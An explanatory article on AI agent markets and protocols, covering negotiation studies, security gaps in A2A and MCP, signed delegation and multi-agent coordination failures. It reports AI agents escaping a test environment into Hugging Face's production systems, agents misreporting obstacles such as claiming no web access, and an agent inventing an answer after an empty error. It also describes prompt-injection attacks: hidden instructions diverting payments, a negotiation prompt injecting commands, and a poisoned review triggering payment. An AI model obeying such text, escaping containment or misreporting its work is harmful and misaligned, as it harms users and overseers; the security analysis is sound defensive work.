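When a perfect search gave each customer agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a realistic keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but they still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. Conversation helped because the agents could learn about amenities only by asking.

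As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

The researchers also found that agents chose the first of three offers in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering fast than from improving their food. That conclusion may go too far. In a companion test of whether agents favour the top of a search list, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers were equally good as well, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. The fall in gains with longer lists is better evidence of harm, and accepting early offers is one plausible cause of that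 fall.

Some businesses in the market also cheated, using fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or hidden instructions to choose them (a form of prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business, so the quality of the model mattered even before any haggling began.

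### Does the stronger model win?

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. They tested 50 products at five budget levels and limited each negotiation to 30 rounds.

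To measure how much money a weak negotiator loses, the researchers compared 39 cases in which all the pairings under study had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. When it bought from GPT-3.5 instead, it got 17.4% off, and GPT-3.5 took in 14.1% less money than DeepSeek-R1 had as seller. Weakness mattered much less on the buying side, where GPT-3.5 paid DeepSeek-R1 only 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 had paid as buyer. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these dollar comparisons depend mainly on the homes.

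Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which Claude agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each got $100 and an agent to buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

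Anthropic had also secretly run three other copies of the market. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best. Comparing sales of the same item across the copies, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. People with Opus also made about two more deals each. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

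The stronger model did better in both experiments, but the results for weak buyers differed. In Zhu and colleagues' study a weak buyer lost little, while in Anthropic's it lost about as much as a weak seller. One possible reason is that Zhu's buyers all knew the retail price, which gave even a weak model a sensible starting point, whereas items like the broken bike in Anthropic's experiment have no published retail price.

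A stronger model can also increase the total gain from a deal as well as its own share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, gave every model the same prompts and compared the results with those of theoretically rational bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable models realised more of the available value and more reliably refused contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal.

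Even good negotiators made serious mistakes. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall bargaining record in Zhu and colleagues' study, but it still exceeded its buyer's budget 2.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so 11.8% of the time. These rates are partly due to a deliberately hard test in which some budgets were below the seller's cost and the buyer should have walked away. No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, but with generous budgets the weaker models sometimes paid more than retail. Typically, the seller asked for the budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match.

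A signed spending limit would stop the first kind of mistake but not the second. AP2 gives some protection by putting the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies rather than the merchant, though a merchant may act as its own payment processor. AP2 can't stop an agent from mentioning the budget in conversation.

The models named here all date from 2025 or earlier, and error rates have probably fallen since, but the gap between strong and weak models may not have narrowed. Many people will use whatever small model comes free with their phone, while a large retailer can pay for the best available.

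### Do instructions matter?

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe an MIT competition that invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini but had different instructions, and they bargained with each other about 120,000 times. Some negotiations were only about price, such as the sale of a chair. Others, such as a lease, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what they cared about least.

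Agents with warm prompts reached more deals and earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues. But they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that both results match research on people.

In a negotiation competition between AI agents, the prompt that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used a tactic that wouldn't work on a person. It inserted commands that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for the best terms that agent had admitted it could accept. Agents that faced it rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which kept it from winning overall. The winning prompt instructed its agent to prepare thoroughly before the first offer by working out its priorities, its walkaway price and the other side's likely aims, and to keep those notes secret. That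 agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale when some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice. Those instructions mostly described a tone, while the best prompts in the MIT competition set out a method, and their writers had time to test them. An instruction to be tough probably adds little to what a model does anyway, but an instruction to calculate a walkaway price, or to attack the other agent, can change the result.

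Opening prices seem to matter more than tone. In the Salesforce study *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood this early and accurately, but that didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Having the agents spell out a trade before each offer made their moves look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

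Anthropic's data fits this. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Their goods may also have been better. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it opened at $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku opened at $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35. If opening offers matter this much, a simple program that always starts high could be enough for a merchant to do well against today's shopping agents.

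### Does the losing side notice?

In Project Deal, participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four copies of the market by what they had ended up with in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus, since at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap things with colleagues, and may not have cared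 much about three dollars.

Still, they could compare what different agents had achieved with the same belongings, which ordinary customers won't be able to do. A customer whose agent sells a bike for $38 sees one completed sale with valid signatures, and can't know that another agent would have got $65.

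## What can go wrong when every agent follows the protocol?

Some failures between agents come from bugs, which are mistakes in one program, and others come from gaps, which are rules missing from the standard. For example, A2A requires a remote agent to check that a client may see a task before returning it. An agent that shows one client's tasks to another breaks this rule, and its developers can fix the bug. If A2A didn't have this rule, developers could follow the standard and still build an agent that shows tasks to the wrong clients. Careful developers might add the check anyway, but a client from another company couldn't count on it.

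MCP has examples of both. Its specification requires servers to clean up the text that tools return, but *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a preliminary study, found a bug in the official software kit, which did no cleaning at all. Mindgard, a security company, describes a gap in the specification released on 28 July 2026. It omits a sentence, included in a proposal for MCP's tasks feature, that required servers to check a client's permission on every request about a task.

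### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications mark how strict a rule is with words in capital letters. Most follow the definitions that Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, wrote for internet standards:

- **MUST** marks an absolute requirement. A2A's rule about checking access to tasks is one.
- **SHOULD** marks a rule that developers may ignore for a good reason, once they have weighed the consequences. MCP clients, for instance, SHOULD validate a tool's results before passing them to the language model.
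- **MAY** marks something optional, such as signing an Agent Card.

A client dealing with an unfamiliar agent can rely only on the rules marked MUST. Making every protection a MUST would add work for every developer, including those whose agents operate only within one company. Bradner advised using the word sparingly, only where programs need it to work together or where it prevents harm. He also warned that the security effects of ignoring a rule "may be very subtle".

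Zheng and Zhang add a fourth case, in which the specification has no rule. A2A, for example, does not limit how much authority one agent may pass to another. Zheng and Zhang would report a violated MUST requirement as a fault, but a missing rule as a feature request.

### Eleven gaps in A2A

*A2ABreak*, from September 2026, is probably the most thorough search for such gaps. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas used Claude models to break the A2A specification into 929 formal statements. Only 283 described a state or a move between states, and most of the rest were about which fields an object must contain. From the 283, the researchers built a single state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which covers the whole interaction from finding a card to the end of a task.

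The models then looked for paths through this machine that would defeat one of the specification's security goals. A path counted only if an attacker could follow it while obeying every MUST and SHOULD, with every optional protection switched on. A company therefore can't close these gaps by turning on more of A2A's own security options.

Five rounds of searching produced 17 candidate attacks. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found that existing rules already prevented four, and discarded one as a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11/15, or 73.3%. The state machine seems to have been essential. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed checking, mostly because existing rules already prevented them.

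The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of all real gaps that the search found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *P* = 11/15, the formula gives 84.6% only if *R* = 1, which would mean the search missed nothing. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's gaps, so this recall covers only the candidates the tool proposed. The precision figure is more useful, though the reviewers were judging their own tool.

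| Stage | Gap | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills on a card | Secrecy, correct results |
| Discovery | No rule settles which signing keys a client should trust | Secrecy |
| First message | A conversation has no owner | Secrecy, correct results |
| Execution | An open stream can continue after a client loses its access | Secrecy |
| Execution | A client can't confirm that a result sent in pieces is intact | Correct results |
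| Execution | A task can change between the permission check and its use | Secrecy, correct results |
| Execution | Nobody verifies the web address that receives updates | Secrecy, availability |
| Pause | An approval can cover more than the person agreed to | Secrecy, correct results |
| Pause | The original user's identity gets lost along a chain | Secrecy |
| Pause | Agents can wait for each other in a circle | Availability |
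| Pause | A paused task can stay paused forever | Availability |

It is debatable whether all 11 are flaws. A2A's designers left many decisions about authorisation to whoever builds the agent, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) calls that boundary deliberate. The researchers excluded deliberate design choices, but they didn't accept a vague reference to "implementations" as one. That seems reasonable for a protocol meant for strangers, because if two companies fill a gap in the specification differently, neither can tell what protection the other provides.

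The study analysed a text and did not attack any running agents. For the three gaps below, the researchers also built machine-checked models that included A2A's existing protections. Each model still reached a forbidden state, and adding the proposed repair prevented it. This is strong evidence that the rules are missing, but it doesn't show how often anyone is harmed. The researchers told the A2A project about the two gaps they consider worst, conversations without an owner and lost identity. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

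### Abilities that nobody has verified

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data format, calls the skills on an Agent Card "largely a descriptive concept", and A2A has no way to verify them.

Suppose a hospital's agent needs to translate patient records and finds a remote agent that advertises medical translation. The remote agent's card has a valid signature, which shows only who published it, and the login works. The remote agent accepts the records, keeps a copy and returns an invented translation. Every message is in the correct format, so the protocol raises no error. If a third agent then uses the translation to write a treatment summary, the summary will contain false information too.

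*A2ABreak* proposes a fix that resembles a professional licence. An outside body tests the agent and signs a statement that links the skill to the agent's identity and key for a limited period. Before handing over sensitive work, the client checks the statement against its own list of trusted bodies. The client mustn't take the body's key from the card, because a dishonest agent could name a "tester" that it controls. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes something similar with verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a client can check without contacting the issuer.

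A licence shows that an agent once passed a test. Its owner can replace the language model the next day, and the client won't notice because execution is opaque. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes processors that can help by isolating a program and giving outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running. The hospital could then insist on the exact version that the outside body tested. But the proof covers only what runs inside the protected hardware, and the translator may send part of the job to another agent. The paper lists proof across a whole chain of agents as an open problem.

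Testing is probably the harder part. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good medical translation, pay for the tests and repeat them whenever the agent changes.

### Conversations with no owner

The context identifier lets a remote agent use information that a client sent earlier in a conversation. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but A2A has no equivalent rule for contexts.

Suppose two law firms use the same research agent, and the first has a long conversation with it about a case. If the second firm opened a new task in that conversation, the agent could draw on the first firm's strategy in its answers. The second firm's messages would also become part of the history and could distort the agent's later advice to the first firm. A check on who owns the task wouldn't catch this, because the second firm owns its new task.

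The intruder needs both a valid login and a valid context identifier. A long random identifier is very hard to guess, so the danger depends a lot on how developers generate identifiers and where they store them. The gap is therefore less alarming than it first sounds, but an identifier leaked in a log file or an error report shouldn't be enough to open a client's history.

The A2A specification does not clearly rule this out. AGNTCY reads one passage as requiring an authorisation check on every operation, while *A2ABreak* reads it as covering only operations on tasks. Even on the broader reading, each agent sets its own boundaries, so an agent that let all its clients share conversations could still claim to comply.

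A simple fix is for the remote agent to record who started each conversation and reject everyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. Developers can do this without waiting for a new version of A2A, and their clients don't need to change. Adding the rule to the standard would let clients rely on it.

Long conversations between cooperating agents can also fail. Eon's engineers found that a remote agent's history kept growing until it exceeded its language model's context window. Conversations worked for twenty minutes and then began to fail, which looked like a bug in Eon's assistant. A2A has no message for reporting that an agent's context is full and that the conversation must restart, so the engineers add a counter to the conversation's identifier and increase it when they need a new conversation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

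### Who asked for this?

The full identity problem arises only with at least three agents. Suppose agent A is a user's assistant, agent B works for a travel company and agent C works for a hotel.

1. The user logs in to A and asks for a room. A knows who the user is.
2. A hands the job to B and logs in as A. B knows only that A is calling.
3. B hands part of it to C and logs in as B. C knows only that B is calling.
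4. C wants to use the user's loyalty account, so it pauses its task and asks for authorisation.
5. B pauses its own task and passes the request to A, which does the same and asks the user.

The user now sees a request that seems to come from A. A2A has no field for the person who started the chain, the agents in between, or the agent that needs the access. Neither the user nor the company that runs the loyalty scheme can tell whether C asked for the loyalty account or B made up the request. C can't confirm that a real customer is behind the booking.

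If B is dishonest, it can keep a credential that passes through it and reuse it later. To prevent this, A2A requires credentials to be protected on their way to the agent that needs them. But nobody can enforce this requirement along a chain of agents when the protocol doesn't identify which agent needs the credential.

Honest agents also give wrong answers when they don't know who is asking. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" depends on the asker, and a remote agent without that information answers as if an anonymous service had asked. Eon's engineers solved this by putting the application, user and session into the context identifier. The remote agent unpacks the identifier and reads the data with that user's access token, so it can see only what the user is allowed to see.

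This works because Eon owns both agents. If an outside company's agent could fill in the same field, it could write anyone's name there. The specification also advises clients not to make up context identifiers unless they know what the server will do with them. A Microsoft engineering post (2026) treats a message's metadata as the natural place for a user ID, but an agent built Eon's way wouldn't look for it there. Both solutions are sensible within a private system, but they don't work together, and a name in either place is an unverified claim unless somebody signs it.

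### Powers that may only shrink

C also needs to know what it is allowed to do for the user. Zheng and Zhang propose a rule for this, which in slightly simplified notation is

delegation[A][B] ⊆ capabilities[A]

The left side is the set of powers A passes to B, and the right side is the set A has. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second, so A can pass on some or all of its powers but can't pass on any it lacks.

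Suppose the user lets A read a calendar and book a hotel:

```text
capabilities[A]  = {read calendar, book hotel}
delegation[A][B] = {book hotel}                  allowed
delegation[B][C] = {book hotel, read calendar}   not allowed
```

The second delegation breaks the rule if B has no calendar access of its own, because A gave B only the power to book. A2A neither states this rule nor carries the information needed to check it. If C requests the calendar, the calendar service has no record that A delegated only booking.

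The rule needs two additions to work well in a market. One concerns powers that an agent already has. The travel company's agent B can presumably cancel any of its customers' bookings. If B passed that power to C, it would satisfy the formula, since B does have it. But the user never had the power to cancel other people's bookings, and this job doesn't require it. A better version compares what each agent receives *for this task*, all the way back to the user:

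grant[C] ⊆ grant[B] ⊆ grant[A] ⊆ the user's own powers

The other problem is that delegated permissions can add up to more than the original limit. Suppose A may spend $300 and gives both B and a fourth agent, D, permission to spend up to $300. Neither permission is larger than A's own, so each delegation passes the test, but together B and D can spend $600. To prevent this, A has to divide the budget between them, or the company that makes the payments has to keep a running total.

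### Signed delegation

*A2ABreak* proposes fixing lost identity with a signed record that travels with the task. This relies on OAuth, the system behind most "log in with" buttons, and especially on its Token Exchange extension. A token is a small signed file that gives its holder certain permissions. When A wants to involve B, it can ask the server that issued its token for a new one with B's name on it and fewer permissions. B can then do the same for C. The server signs each token and can refuse any request for more permissions than the old one gave.

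AGNTCY has published a sample of what such a token might contain. Adapted to the hotel booking and simplified, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {"sub": "agent-B", "act": {"sub": "agent-A"}}
  },
  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint of agent C's key"},
  "taskId": "hotel-12",
  "actions": ["book-hotel"],
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The `sub` field at the top names the user. The nested `act` fields name the agent that is acting now and the agents before it. The token covers one action on one task and expires at the time in `exp`.

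The `cnf` field ties the token to one holder. Anyone who gets hold of an ordinary token can use it, but to use this one, C must also prove that it has a particular private key. If B kept a copy, B couldn't use it without C's key. A token can also name the one service that should accept it, so a copy would be useless elsewhere.

AGNTCY doesn't issue tokens like this yet. It offers *task-based access control*, in which an administrator writes rules about which tools an agent may use. Each rule can allow a tool, deny it or require a person's approval. The software checks the rules on every call, so a change can take effect at the next call instead of when a token expires.

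In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a website's checkout is slow, and to fix it if that is safe. The agent hands the job to a specialist agent, which the rules allow to read logs freely but not to restart the payments service without approval. The engineer should then see a request for that one action, next to the original goal, and the approval should cover nothing else. A link between the approval system and A2A's pause is missing, as is the token that records the decision.

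A rule about "restart" can apply only if the software can detect a request for a restart. MCP calls name the tool, but an A2A message may contain only an English sentence, which the specialist's language model interprets. AGNTCY therefore proposes that the client also declare which actions it expects the job to involve. The declaration could only reduce the client's existing permissions, since otherwise a client could give itself new ones just by declaring them.

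Delegation between companies is harder still, because B's company may not accept tokens from A's server. Usually someone has to register each agent with each partner in advance and manage a shared secret. A draft internet standard would instead let an agent use a web address as its name, and the partner's server would fetch the agent's details and public keys from that address. MCP already recommends this method for agents that aren't already registered.

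There are many proposals. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) combines token exchange with proof that the holder has the right key, and IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) limits the powers of a group of agents and of each member. Both are individual drafts, not standards, and expire after six months unless somebody updates them. Since the repair works only if every agent in the chain uses the same format, settling on one standard, even a mediocre one, might do more good than having several excellent drafts.

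### What a valid signature can't show

If all of this worked, C's request would name the user, every agent in between and the single action that the user allowed. But the request still wouldn't show that C is good at booking hotels. C could choose a noisy room at twice the normal price without exceeding its permissions. It could also be dishonest in ways that the token doesn't cover, for example by selling the user's travel dates.

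AGNTCY acknowledges a related limit of its *badges*, signed documents that identify an agent and can include its Agent Card. A badge shows where the agent comes from, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the badge's issuer, because a fraudulent company can have a valid badge.

Narrow permissions also do little against an agent that breaks in. AGNTCY's main example of why they are needed is an OpenAI test in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower credentials could have limited what the agents did with any keys they obtained, but wouldn't have closed the flaw.

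Finally, a signed chain conflicts somewhat with opaque execution. A travel company may not want every hotel and payment firm to know which subcontractors it uses. A token could replace some names with codes that only an investigator can look up, but then the user would again know less about who is asking.

Signed delegation would still be worth having, because it would allow two things A2A doesn't provide today. If something went wrong with the hotel booking, the user could find out which agent acted and with whose permission, and the loyalty company could refuse a copied credential.

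### Do other protocols do better?

Anbiaee and colleagues compared A2A with MCP, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). They considered 12 risks across three stages of an agent's lifecycle: setup, operation and updating. They rated each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. A product of 1 or 2 counted as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

| Protocol | How agents establish identity | Setting up | Running | Updating |
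|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | They can register without a strict check | Higher than A2A | High | High |
| A2A | They log in by standard methods, but names need not be unique | Middle of the range | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Agora | They declare it themselves, and proof is optional | Higher than A2A | High | High |
| ANP | They prove it with unique cryptographic identifiers | Low to medium | Mixed | Lower than the others |

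No protocol was low-risk at every stage. ANP did best at the start because an agent can't simply take another agent's name. A2A benefits from using ordinary web logins, which tend to limit the damage from a stolen token to one agent.

The researchers based these ratings on their reading of each design, not on real incidents, so small differences don't mean much. They were also a little too hard on A2A when they treated Agent Cards as unsigned, since A2A allows signing.

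Anbiaee and colleagues did test one risk, in MCP. They connected a client to two payment servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a tool with the same name. When the client took the first tool on the list, it picked the hostile server in either all 100 trials or none, depending on the order. When the two descriptions were identical and the client broke ties at random, it picked the hostile server 52 times out of 100, about what chance would produce. MCP gave the client no better way to choose, because it doesn't require a link between a tool's name and its provider.

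Zheng and Zhang wrote down 11 security principles, such as verifiable identity, explicit consent for sensitive actions, complete records, and powers that can only shrink. They then checked small mathematical models of five protocols against these principles. The protocols were MCP, A2A, ANP, an Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They found violations in 33 of the 55 pairings of principle and protocol.

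The total of 33 includes violations of principles that a protocol's designers never claimed it would satisfy, so it isn't a count of security holes. The models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, which is enough to prove that a violation is possible but not that a larger system is safe. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software, but are withholding the details until developers have had time to respond.

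Anbiaee and colleagues consider ANP's identity system the strongest of the four protocols, while Zheng and Zhang call its specification the least mature of their five. Both could be right, since a protocol can have good identifiers and vague rules about everything else. But Zheng and Zhang expand the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", so they may have had a different document in mind.

### When safe protocols are combined

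A protocol is usually safe only under certain assumptions, and a second protocol can break them. One example is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in its input for an instruction.

Suppose an assistant uses MCP to read hotel reviews and A2A to give work to a company's payment agent. One review contains an instruction for AI agents to send a deposit to a certain account. If the assistant could only read and summarise, the worst result would be a strange summary. The payment agent is also fairly safe by itself, because it accepts requests only from clients that have logged in. But the assistant has logged in, so if it mistakes the instruction for part of its job, the payment agent receives a valid request and sends the money.

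The A2A request doesn't show that the idea came from a review. Security researchers call the assistant a *confused deputy* because it has real authority and uses it for someone who has none. A signed token wouldn't necessarily help, because the right agent is making the request with the right key. A token that covered only hotel bookings would help, and so would having the payment agent ask a person to approve any new recipient.

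A2A can also bring in such text on its own. Ghumare reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that the descriptions and examples on an Agent Card can contain hidden instructions for the client's language model. Signing doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can sign its own card.

Zheng and Zhang modelled five ways to combine protocols, and 20 of the 21 safety conditions they checked across them failed. In one combination, a power that needs a person's consent under one protocol becomes available without it when the request goes through a protocol that has no consent step. In the worst case, a chain in which one tool server passes requests to another, all five conditions failed. Zheng and Zhang consider this combination the most common in practice.

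Their results don't quite show that safe protocols become unsafe together. MCP already has a problem with untrusted text before anyone connects it to A2A, and the connection makes the consequences worse. The number 20 also depends on how the researchers modelled the *bridge*, the program that links two protocols. No protocol has rules for bridges, so the model bridge lacked protections that a careful company might add. The consent example is more convincing, because a protocol without a consent step can be adequate for harmless requests but unsafe once someone uses it for dangerous ones.

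Bridges are also hard to monitor. In Zheng and Zhang's analysis, neither protocol records what happens inside them. An investigator might find the hotel review in one log and the payment in another, with nothing to connect them.

Eon's engineers met a version of this problem without any attacker. When a remote agent fails, it may send an error message that contains no ordinary text. The software that prepares input for a language model may drop messages without text, which is usually harmless. In this case, Eon's assistant asked a question, received nothing, didn't notice and made up an answer from what it already had. The engineers now turn every error into text that the model can read. With the first version of this fix, the assistant cited a single old error on every later turn until the engineers told it to ask the remote agent again.

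## Do agents that share a goal work well together?

Agents that share a goal often don't work well together, even when each is good at its own part of the job. A shared goal removes the motive to deceive, but agents can still miscoordinate. Suppose two coding agents are improving the same calendar program. One changes every date to the European format while the other writes a feature that relies on the American format. Both plans are sensible, but the combined program breaks. Problems can also arise when one agent knows that an important customer needs the old format and the other, not knowing this, removes it, or when each agent assumes that the other has run the tests.

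Agents that share a goal sometimes fail to ask each other for information they need. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with agents built on recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with its own documents. In one legal task, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided". Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead never asked for it. The finished document still scored 0.75 out of 1, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Lead agents tended to contact another agent when the task said which documents that agent held, but often contacted none when they had to find this out themselves.

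### The arithmetic of handoffs

Suppose five agents produce a product manual in sequence. The first collects the facts, and the others write, translate, lay out and publish. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

With ten such steps it falls to about 60%.

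Failures would compound in the same way for a single agent that did all five steps, so this alone isn't an argument against teams. A team does worse if its handoffs add more failures. If each of the four handoffs loses something important 3% of the time, the chance of a good manual falls from 77% to about 69%.

A team can also do better if its agents check each other. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors after each step and the agent then gets one more try. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all five succeed about 94% of the time. This estimate is probably too optimistic for agents that run on the same model, because the checker may miss exactly the mistakes the first agent makes.

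Agents rarely check each other this way unless something forces them to. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test a colleague's factual claim. In one run, a team needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and the only agent with web access reported that it had none. Its built-in browsing tool was blocked, but it never tried another route, and the team failed. In a similar run, another agent found the answer with a simple command. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

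### A catalogue of failures

The best-known attempt to sort such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it by closely reading 150 records of agents at work. They then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
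|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

Agents that withheld information caused under 1% of the failures, and agents that ignored another agent's input caused about 2%. Agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning caused 13%. MAST classifies this mismatch as misalignment between agents, but an agent working alone could make the same mistake. The catalogue is therefore useful for deciding what to look for in a team's records, but it is a poor measure of how many failures teamwork adds, since it doesn't subtract those a single agent would have had anyway.

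Cemri and colleagues also tried fixes to ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents. Clarifying the role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Reorganising the team to add a check against the original aim raised it by 15.6 points. Neither change altered the language model, so part of the problem was how people had set up the team.

### Pairs of coding agents

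To measure how much teamwork hurts performance, researchers have to give the same work to a team and to a single agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task involved building two features that could work together but usually required changes to the same code. In the team condition, two agents each built one feature in a separate copy of the program. They could send messages but couldn't see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent built both features.

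Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent working alone. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps talking to each other. Their messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so their edits didn't conflict but the combined code failed when run. Early planning also reduced conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

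The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

On a small set of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop is arithmetic, as with handoffs, because more agents means more features that all have to work. If each agent in a pair succeeds independently about 83% of the time, which gives the observed 68.6%, then three should succeed together 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were 10 and 17 points lower, which is a rough estimate of how much larger teams reduce success beyond that effect.

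Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, usually gain from extra members. But they tested only AI agents, and human programmers who couldn't see each other's code might struggle too.

### When does a team beat one agent?

The tasks in CooperBench were chosen to have parts that interfere with each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used a wider range of tasks to compare one agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the configurations had the same tools and instructions, and roughly the same total computing budget so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

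Teams did best at financial analysis, where a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work divides naturally, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations.

Teams of agents did worst at planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent scored 56.8%, and every kind of team scored lower, with the worst at 17.0%. The task is a short sequence of steps: look up the recipe, move the materials, and craft the object. One team assigned an agent to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

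Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination takes just as much work, but the exact threshold is uncertain. In their own data, a team of equal peers did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and adding a coordinator lowered performance on computer-terminal tasks where a single agent scored only 34.4%. The statistical term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents was only suggestive once the researchers corrected for testing many terms at once. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems a better guide than the threshold.

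### Coordinator, peers or independent workers?

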